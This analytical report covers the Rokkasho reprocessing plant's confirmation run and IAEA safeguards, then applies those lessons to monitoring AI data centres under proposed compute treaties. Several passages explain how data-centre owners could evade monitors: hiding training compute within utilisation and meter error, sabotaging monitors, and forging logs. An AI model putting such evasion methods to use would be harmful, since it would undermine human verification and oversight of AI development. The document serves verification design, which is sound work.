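JNFL responded within weeks. On 18 June it told a meeting at the industry ministry that it would start treating the stored solutions and waste as early as possible, and on 29 June its president said this might have to begin before completion. By 22 July the company had decided to start before completion. Until then it had planned to do this work, the confirmation run, after completion but before cutting new fuel.

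Yamanaka then played down his request. He told reporters on 15 July that he did not regard the matter as urgent, and on 29 July that he had no memory of telling JNFL to treat the waste left from the active tests. Masano accused him of backing away. His later remarks are hard to reconcile with his earlier ones, though in May he had described a general duty of reprocessing plants and had not set an amount or a date.

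Politics may have influenced JNFL too. According to Shimada, Aomori's governor said in late March that he would not accept new deliveries of spent fuel at an interim store in the prefecture because the review was so slow. On 3 July the governor asked the national government to make JNFL produce a more realistic schedule. Power companies with crowded fuel pools needed that store, so an early sign that Rokkasho worked would have helped them.

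### What the confirmation run will do

JNFL described the run in detail to the NRA on 7 September. The company wants to find out whether equipment that has been idle for years is blocked or no longer works, to confirm that the melters can process waste at the required rate, and to turn stored liquids into solids, which are easier to keep safe.

For each melter, operators will heat the glass and make a trial pour, then feed in imitation waste and carry out the compulsory leak check. They will switch to real waste without stopping the melter, check the supply pipes for leaks, continue making glass, and then drain the melter. Running continuously should spare the melters an extra cycle of heating and cooling. JNFL blamed rapid cooling for the cracked ceiling brick.

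JNFL plans to leave some liquid in the waste tanks, partly so that it can stir their contents evenly and partly to help the melters run steadily in future. The work appears as "test treatment" in the record of JNFL's July meeting with the NRA, and campaigners objected that this could mean treating only a small part of the 229 cubic metres in store. At the required rate, the two melters together would need about 68 days to process all of it. A run that long would be a much better test than any trial so far, because metals build up over time. A run of a few days would mostly repeat what JNFL showed in 2013.

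The real waste has an advantage over any imitation because it contains the metals that caused the trouble, but it is old. The fuel had cooled for at least four years before JNFL cut it, and JNFL stopped cutting in 2008, so the waste has had at least 22 years to lose heat. JNFL's new minimum cooling time for fuel is fifteen years. Success with the stored waste would be good evidence that the melters work, but it would not show that they can handle the hottest waste they could receive.

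The shears will not cut any fuel during the run, and the dissolver will handle only wash liquids. JNFL will therefore not test these first steps of the process on spent fuel until the plant starts operating.

The run's leak checks are compulsory, but the NRA told JNFL in July that it regarded any work beyond the technical standards as voluntary. In September JNFL removed the melters' capacity from its list of compulsory inspections. Campaigners wanted the NRA to confirm the glass-making itself rather than leave it to its on-site inspectors' routine work. Their concern has some force, because a melter's failure to reach 70 litres an hour would be obvious but would not necessarily stop JNFL from receiving its certificate.

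JNFL has promised to change its safety rules so that reprocessing must stop when glass-making stops, which would matter more in the long run. In January 2008, it cut another 30 tonnes of fuel while its glass melter was out of action.

The run would also begin before JNFL had finished preparing for accidents under the new standards. The company argued that its existing measures were sufficient, because the stored liquids contain only a few per cent of the radioactivity it assumed in its safety assessment. If power failed, staff would run the cooling from generator trucks and use portable compressors to blow hydrogen out of the tanks. They practise this once a year and test the machines every month.

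On 7 September the NRA made three requests but did not reject the plan. JNFL had to continue its full explanation of the amended application. It had to work out how a run before completion fitted with the new standards, the safety rules and the compulsory inspections. And it had to specify where it would use substitute inspections and carry out more direct ones. JNFL accepted all three. The last request suggests that the NRA still thought JNFL wanted to prove too much from records.

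### Plutonium will move before completion

The confirmation run will move more plutonium than just the traces in the waste. JNFL's diagrams show staff treating concentrated plutonium solution, evaporating it, mixing it with uranium solution and turning the mixture into MOX powder. The powder will go into cans and canisters and then to the store. Nearly every step after the dissolver will be active again.

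The IAEA's monitors on these steps will therefore have to be ready before completion. This is an inference from the material involved, as JNFL's list of preparations for the run covers inspections, test-use approval, safety rules and written procedures, but not safeguards equipment. In June the company said it was strengthening its own safeguards organisation, but it linked this to future operation. Under the older plan, the IAEA could have waited for the certificate before making its final checks, but now it has to be ready by a date that JNFL and the NRA have not yet agreed on.

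The run will be an awkward first test for the monitoring software. JNFL will repeatedly send small amounts of the concentrated plutonium solution back to mix with wash liquids until the evaporator can handle the mixture. If it adds 10 litres of solution containing 200 g of plutonium a litre to 990 litres of plutonium-free wash liquid, the tank will hold 1,000 litres at 2 g a litre. A 40-litre loss would be 8 kg of plutonium from the concentrated solution but only 80 g from the mixture.

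A pressure gauge measures the same missing volume in both cases, so inspectors will need to know the concentration at each stage to judge how serious a discrepancy is, and this will probably require frequent samples. The transfers will also differ from those in normal production, so the software may raise alarms about movements that JNFL has declared in advance.

Even so, the run is useful to the IAEA. Inspectors can test the tank monitors, the powder detectors and the joint laboratory on a limited amount of plutonium, with no new fuel coming in behind it. The run will also turn the solution into powder in canisters, which inspectors can count and seal. If the tank monitors were not ready, the IAEA would lose its best available chance to test them, and inspectors would have to reconstruct the plutonium's movements from samples and JNFL's records.

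### The schedule in September 2026

As of 7 September, JNFL's official target was still to finish by the end of March 2027, and it had not announced a 28th postponement. Aomori's governor had said in the spring that completion "will definitely be delayed". JNFL warned in its 28 July progress report that starting the confirmation run early might change the schedule. At a meeting on 6 August, the company promised to tell Aomori and Rokkasho village promptly if the date had to move, and the industry ministry asked it for a schedule it was likely to meet.

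The governor was probably right. If JNFL used the full four months to prepare the amended application, it would file in early October and have less than six months left. In that time the NRA would have to approve the design and the safety rules, and JNFL would have to finish the inspections, carry out the run and complete the accident drills. In August 2024 the company had allowed six months for inspections and drills alone. Some of the work can overlap, and inspectors have already started on the accessible equipment, but JNFL has since added the run to its plan.

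The operation plan that JNFL published in January assumes that the target will be met. IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives the plan's first and last years, and papers from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission add the figures for FY2028.

| Financial year | Spent fuel to process | Plutonium to separate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | None |
| 2027 | 70 tonnes, all in the second half | 0.6 tonnes |
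| 2028 | 170 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes |
| 2030 | 400 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

A later completion date would not necessarily delay the first fuel by the same amount. Kansai Electric argued in July that the gap between completion and operation could shrink, presumably because JNFL would already have done the confirmation run. The completion date is therefore less useful than it was. In August, Kansai Electric told Fukui that JNFL was still discussing with the NRA how to define completion and the start of operation.

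The slow start helps inspectors. In the first half-year, JNFL would separate 600 kg of plutonium, rather less than in 2006. Even in FY2030 the plant would run at only half its design capacity, so the monitors would not operate at full production until the 2030s at the earliest.

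## What this record means for monitors in AI data centres

Inspectors have used monitors at Rokkasho for twenty years, although the plant cut fuel for little more than two of those years. Nobody has comparable experience with AI data centres, where companies use specialised chips called accelerators to train and run AI models. Several groups have drafted agreements that would limit this work and put monitors inside the data centres, but no international agreement in force in late 2026 appears to require them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) still treated such agreements as something for the future.

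The proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards in a general way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking a data centre's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, so that nobody can build a hidden room for undeclared chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. None of the proposals appears to cite Rokkasho, so the comparison between that plant and a data centre is an inference that AI verification specialists have yet to test.

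### What the proposals would install

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors' approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

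The draft lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips themselves. Other plans are less complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors and five included tamper-proof cameras. Only four included monitoring devices attached to the chips from outside, and those four also included checks built into the chips.

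| Measure | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in the building | Usable now |
| Seals and tamper-evident cases | Whether anyone has opened a server or a monitor | Seals exist; strong server cases need development |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Meters exist; interpreting the readings is difficult |
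| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | Mostly designs |
| Checks built into chips | Which programs and data a chip used | Limited versions exist, with weak security |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports the first row. It rated physical inspection as deployable today, but noted that inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. For seals, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) described the IAEA's use of them on nuclear material as the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection.

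A network tap copies some of the data passing through a cable so that a trusted computer can compare it with what the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed a gateway device that would do this for all traffic entering or leaving a group of chips, but offered only a schematic design. Tapping the traffic between individual chips is harder, and Baker, Kulp and their co-authors warned that it would require redesigning some of the hardware beside the chips.

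### From a power reading to a hidden training run

A power meter does not measure computation. Baker and colleagues therefore described several kinds of "compute accounting", which compares the work the owner declares with the work the chips could have done. One version counts chip-hours, meaning the number of active chips multiplied by the hours they run. The declared work explains this many of them:

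chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its peak. Suppose an owner declares a training run of 1.8 × 10²³ operations, and inspectors assume a utilisation of 50%. At that rate, the run would take 100,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 110,000, the owner still has to explain the other 10,000.

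But the owner may have better engineers than the inspectors assumed. If they reach a utilisation of 55%, the declared run needs only about 91,000 chip-hours. The owner could use the other 9,000 for secret work, and the total would still match what the inspectors expected. Those hours are enough for about 1.8 × 10²² operations, and a run of that size would need approval under Scher's draft. Even a perfect power meter would not detect it. Baker and colleagues suggested also checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared program, though they acknowledged that an owner might find a way to imitate the pattern.

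### Timing, testing and upkeep

The proposals differ widely on how soon any of this could start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they reviewed would need years of research. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put trial inspections of data centres in the last of five phases for an international agency and warned that building such institutions could take decades.

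The draft treaty's timetable is much tighter. Countries would have 120 days to find their large groups of chips, bring them into declared buildings and submit a register. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. This fallback makes the timetable more plausible, because the timetable does not depend on every monitor being ready, but switching off chips could be very expensive for the owner.

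Baker and colleagues recommended running pilot programmes, then having expert attackers try to defeat the devices, and only then manufacturing them in bulk. That order would have suited Rokkasho, where the IAEA and JNFL were still developing the central data system when the plant was nearly built. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a worldwide chip registry and hardware limits on computation, without assuming that the technology was mature.

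Upkeep is the least developed part of the proposals, which seem to focus more on tampering than on ordinary wear. Baker and colleagues wanted inspectors to routinely examine a random sample of tamper-evident cases, and Scher's draft would have a technical body update the verification methods. Neither measure specifies who recalibrates a meter, how often, or what happens to the accounts if it has drifted.

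### How a data centre enters service

Builders of large data centres usually finish the power and cooling for one hall, bring that hall into use and carry on with the next. Before any chips arrive, engineers test the electrical equipment with load banks, which are large heaters that draw as much power as the servers will. They cut the mains supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over, and check that the cooling can remove the heat.

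Technicians then install the racks and connect the cables. They run demanding test programs for hours or days to expose chips likely to fail early, a step called burn-in. They also test the network, because thousands of chips may exchange data constantly during a training run. The owner then starts real workloads, often in part of the hall. Technicians replace failed parts throughout, and after several years the owner may replace the whole generation of chips.

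These steps offer inspectors something like Rokkasho's series of tests:

| Stage | What inspectors could test | What would remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| Load banks | Power meters against a known load, camera views, backup power | Network taps and checks on chips |
| Burn-in | All the devices, on real chips running known programs | The owner's own programs |
| First workloads | Whether readings match the owner's declarations | Errors and alarms at full load |
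| Chip replacement | New connections and the records of removed chips | The new chips' normal behaviour, until they have run for a while |

Load-bank tests resemble the water tests. Load banks produce real heat and draw real power, but at a steady rate, whereas the power used by a large training run can swing sharply as thousands of chips pause to exchange results.

During burn-in, data-centre inspectors could test nearly every monitoring device on the real chips before the owner loads anything secret. They could also supply the test program and use it to calibrate the devices. Inspectors at Rokkasho lacked this advantage because many of the plant's neutron detectors had nothing useful to measure until plutonium was already in the process.

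### Installing monitors while access is easy

The strongest reason to install safeguards equipment early at Rokkasho was that people could not enter the shielded cells once dissolved fuel had contaminated them. In a data centre, by contrast, technicians can reach the racks at any time, and several of the proposed devices are attractive because engineers could add them to chips already in use.

The remaining reasons for installing monitors early are money, secrecy and construction. If a 100 MW site has 70,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each and last four years, the chips are worth $2.1 billion and lose about $1.4 million of value a day, so a week's stoppage to fit monitors would waste about $10 million. Secrecy matters more once the owner has loaded a valuable AI model, which a foreign inspector working inside the servers might try to steal. Inspectors can also check more easily for hidden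 rooms, undeclared power cables and unmetered generators while the walls and floors are still open.

Nuclear inspectors learned before Rokkasho that late notice makes safeguards harder to install. Ehinger and Johnson recalled that, in the early 1970s, the operator of a new plant did not have to send the IAEA its design information until six months before the plant opened. By then the plant was built, and workers had to fit any safeguards equipment into the finished structure. Inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same problem at every data centre that already existed when the treaty took effect.

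Owners can also install equipment too early. The IAEA received the drawings for Rokkasho before it knew what it needed, and there is still no agreed standard network tap for AI chips. An owner who bought one now might have to throw it away. For a new data centre, it would make more sense to leave rack space, spare cable routes and a separate power supply for monitors, and to check the building's layout during construction. This costs little compared with stopping the chips later. The reasons to plan early for monitors in data centres are therefore cost and access, without the physical deadline that existed at Rokkasho.

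### Accepting the monitors again at each stage of load

A monitor that is good enough for the first hall may be inadequate for the whole site. We assume that the power meters have an error of 1% and each accelerator draws 1.4 kW, including its share of server, network and cooling power.

| Site's load | Error of 1% | Accelerators the error could hide | Time for them to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
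| 10 MW | 0.1 MW | About 70 | About 5 months |
| 100 MW | 1 MW | About 700 | About 16 days |

The last column assumes that the accelerators are H100s and share the work perfectly. It scales up a figure from Scher and colleagues, who calculated that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit in their draft. If each chip used less power, more chips could be hidden in the same number of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW each. At that rate, 1 MW could hide about 1,000.

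The meter's error is still 1% at 100 MW, but more computing could go undetected within that error than at 10 MW. If a treaty accepted the meter only once, at 10 MW, it would have accepted the risk of a hidden violation that took five months, but at 100 MW the same violation could take about two weeks. The acceptance test should therefore limit undetected computing in terms of accelerators or operations, and inspectors should check the meter against that limit again whenever a new hall opens.

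Using more meters helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose a 100 MW site has 100 meters, each covering 1 MW with a standard deviation of 1%. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the site is

√100 × 0.01 MW = 0.1 MW

If the same faulty instrument calibrated every meter, the errors all go in the same direction, like those of a badly calibrated tank at Rokkasho, and add up to 1 MW. Inspectors at a data centre would therefore need to compare the rack meters with an independent meter for the whole hall, and repeat the comparison as the load grows.

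Normal operation also causes variation. Baker and colleagues noted that the speed of one large training run at Meta varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because temperature affects the chips. Inspectors would need to record that pattern before they could recognise a suspicious change of the same size.

Larger sites also produce more false alarms. If a site has one sensor for each accelerator and each sensor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, inspectors would have about seven alarms a day to explain at 10 MW and about seventy at 100 MW. They could handle seven by hand, but for seventy they would need software already trained to recognise the ordinary causes. Rokkasho never ran at full production for long enough to test this.

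Deciding how much hidden computing to tolerate is partly a political question. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalled that in the talks before the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, each government's position reflected how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, and neither position came from a technical expert. Engineers can calculate that 1% means 700 accelerators, but governments would have to decide whether that is too many.

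### Keeping health records while chips are idle

The draft treaty would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would then have to confirm, possibly for years, that the chips in these idle halls stayed off. Without that requirement, long idle periods like Rokkasho's would probably be rare, because owners have good reasons to keep expensive chips busy.

In an idle hall, a working power meter and a dead one both read zero, and a camera frozen on a picture of a quiet room looks much like one that works. Inspectors can tell working instruments from failed ones only from state-of-health data. The monitors also need their own power supply, because otherwise switching off the hall would switch them off too. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, noted that US and Soviet teams watching each other's missile factories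 during the Cold War had independent power for their equipment.

Small failure rates add up over a long wait. Assume that 5% of monitors fail each year, that the failures are unrelated, and that any failure leaves a gap in the record. The share with an unbroken record after a number of years is

unbroken share = 0.95^years

After 2.5 years, 88% of the monitors still have an unbroken record. After 20 years, roughly the time since Rokkasho's active tests began, only 36% do. If a hall needs unbroken records from four monitors, the chance that all four have one falls from 60% after 2.5 years to less than 2% after 20. These figures are illustrative, not measured at Rokkasho or in any data centre, and real equipment tends to fail more often as it ages. The example shows why a treaty that works well during a short pilot could have serious gaps later.

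According to Baker, the IAEA uses cameras and seals partly because an unbroken record saves inspectors from having to count again. If the record had a gap, inspectors could recount chips fairly easily, since chips can have serial numbers and stay whole. In that respect a data centre is more like a store of fuel assemblies than a tank of plutonium solution.

If a monitor on a plutonium tank fails, inspectors can take a fresh sample to find out how much plutonium is there now, but counting the chips in a rack after its monitor fails wouldn't tell them what the chips did during the gap. It would only confirm that every chip is present. The owner's logs might help, but a dishonest owner could have altered them. Overlapping monitors are therefore more important in a data centre than at Rokkasho. Two independent monitors on the same rack preserve the record as long as someone repairs a failed monitor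 before the other one fails, and the health data show whether that happened.

### Paying for replacement and re-validation

At Rokkasho, spare parts for the electronics of the powder detectors had gone out of production within two decades. In a data centre, the chips will probably be replaced before the monitoring equipment becomes obsolete. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years. A new generation of chips may have different connectors, use more power and run the same program differently. A monitor in perfect condition could therefore still need re-validation because its old baseline no longer applies.

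When a data centre changes chips, inspectors would need a new baseline as well as new settings. One of Baker and colleagues' methods is to run a declared program on similar chips in a secure place and record how much power it uses. Inspectors would have to obtain some of the new chips, secure them and run the comparison before the owner filled a hall with them. They would need two baselines during the changeover, because old and new chips would be working side by side.

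Checks built into the chips are the hardest to repair. An owner can update some software, but a hardware flaw usually remains until someone replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing four million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices are easier to replace, but the most precise setup could require one for each chip, which would mean millions of devices. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

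Routine repairs would also create a lot of paperwork. If 5% of the 70,000 accelerators at a 100 MW site failed each year, technicians would remove about ten a day. Under Scher's draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and moving it requires 14 days' notice. The rule is sensible because an owner could otherwise report good chips as broken and use them elsewhere. But inspectors would need a sealed store on the site and a quick way to record each swap, or the register would soon be wrong.

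Monitoring needs funding every year. The IAEA spent roughly $150 million on verification in 2022, according to Baker. If monitors and their upkeep cost 1% of the chips' price each year, a single 100 MW site would need $21 million, about a seventh of that sum. An agency of the IAEA's size could not cover many such sites unless their owners paid. Cost can also lead governments to drop monitoring. According to Baker, the US–Russian New START treaty left out the permanent monitoring of missile factories that earlier treaties had included, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

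### Speed and short-lived chips

An empty data hall can be up and running within months, while JNFL spent more than three years on the chemical and uranium tests alone. No owner would accept tests that took so long. However, much of the work at Rokkasho was slow because each tank had a different shape and had to be calibrated separately. A data hall repeats the same few rack designs hundreds or thousands of times, so inspectors could do most of the testing at a pilot site and use burn-in to check that the monitoring devices still work after installation.

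Early preparation matters more under these conditions, because a monitor that arrives six months late might miss a hall's entire opening. Repeated acceptance is still practical if each round takes days. The advice about idle periods mostly doesn't apply to a site that goes straight into service, but it applies fully to halls that a treaty has ordered to shut down.

The short life of chips weakens the case for installing all the monitoring equipment at the start, since inspectors can open the racks and fit something better each time chips are replaced. Inspectors should also seldom need to keep twenty-year-old equipment working through a restart, as they may at Rokkasho, but they would have to re-validate it more often. Cameras, building meters and data systems could outlast several generations of chips, so inspectors would still need to account for their ageing.

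### Nothing left to weigh

The most fundamental difference from reprocessing is that computation leaves no material behind to measure. An operation on a chip uses electricity and produces heat, but nobody can later collect the operations and compare the total with the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* adds that computing power has many more ordinary uses than nuclear material, so the presence of chips alone is weak evidence of the owner's intentions.

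Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can count the chips instead. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay, treats chips as the scarce resource to track in place of nuclear material. Krawec likens a list of all the hardware in a data centre to a nuclear inventory, but rated its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one. Counting chips would show whether any had left the building, but not what the rest had computed. The chip-hour accounts that fill this gap depend on an uncertain estimate of utilisation.

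Rokkasho's material balance therefore has no close equivalent in a data centre. The practical lessons about monitors do not depend on it, but continuous records of the monitors' health matter more without it, because the monitors might provide most of the evidence there will ever be.

### A first hall is already dangerous

Another objection is that the owner of a partly opened data centre could break the agreement before inspectors had finished calibrating their monitors on real workloads. A first hall of 10 MW could hold about 7,000 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 40 hours if they shared the work perfectly.

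Rokkasho had the same problem. Inspectors were still calibrating many of their instruments when the plant processed the first 30 tonnes of fuel. At the average yield of the first two steps of the active test, that fuel contained nearly 250 kg of plutonium, or about 30 significant quantities. But the inspectors had a month to detect the loss of one significant quantity, while monitors at a data centre might have less than two days.

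Monitors therefore have to pass acceptance tests before each increase in load, starting with tests on known programs before a hall does any real work. If a device needs real workloads for its final calibration, inspectors could limit the number of chips running or stay in the hall until the calibration is finished. Early installation also matters more in data centres. The lessons about idleness and replacement still apply.

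### If the owner is a rival

Japan wanted the IAEA to succeed at Rokkasho. When the agency found false readings in the input tank, JNFL cut away the parts that caused them. A rival state might refuse to make such a change, argue about secrecy for a year, or let a monitor break and call it an accident. In the example above, ordinary failures would leave gaps in 12% of the records within 2.5 years, which would make a few deliberate failures hard to spot.

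The draft treaty's rule that unverifiable chips must be switched off makes sabotaging monitors less attractive, because the owner loses the use of the chips. But if applied strictly, the rule would also punish honest owners whose monitors break. A site with 1,000 monitors and a 5% annual failure rate would have about one failure a week, so the rule could work only with overlapping monitors, spare parts and a fixed time for repairs.

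Rivals have accepted intrusive monitoring before. American and Soviet teams of thirty lived near the missile factories and checked vehicles leaving the gates, but did not go inside. AI monitoring devices, however, would sit among the most valuable computers in the country, and each side would worry that the other's devices were spying. Baker and colleagues proposed that both sides agree on simple designs, take apart a random sample of the devices and limit what data can leave the building. Baker judged that substantial preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. That is a reasonable reading of the treaties, but still a forecast about equipment that engineers have yet to build or test.

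The Japanese experience is least helpful on the use of the owner's own data. At the Karlsruhe plant in the 1970s and 1980s, inspectors relied on the operator's paper charts for 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson thought this was acceptable because falsifying so many charts by hand and keeping them consistent would have taken great effort. In a data centre, one program could produce thousands of consistent false logs. Health records are therefore useful against a rival only if they come from equipment that the inspectors control and can authenticate.

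Installing a monitoring device early gives a hostile owner's engineers more time to study it for weaknesses. Inspectors could reduce this risk by fitting cables and housings during construction and adding the sensitive parts just before burn-in. They could still repeat the acceptance tests with their own test programs as the load grew. Replacing a device would be slower than at Rokkasho, because both sides would have to examine every new design before either would trust it.
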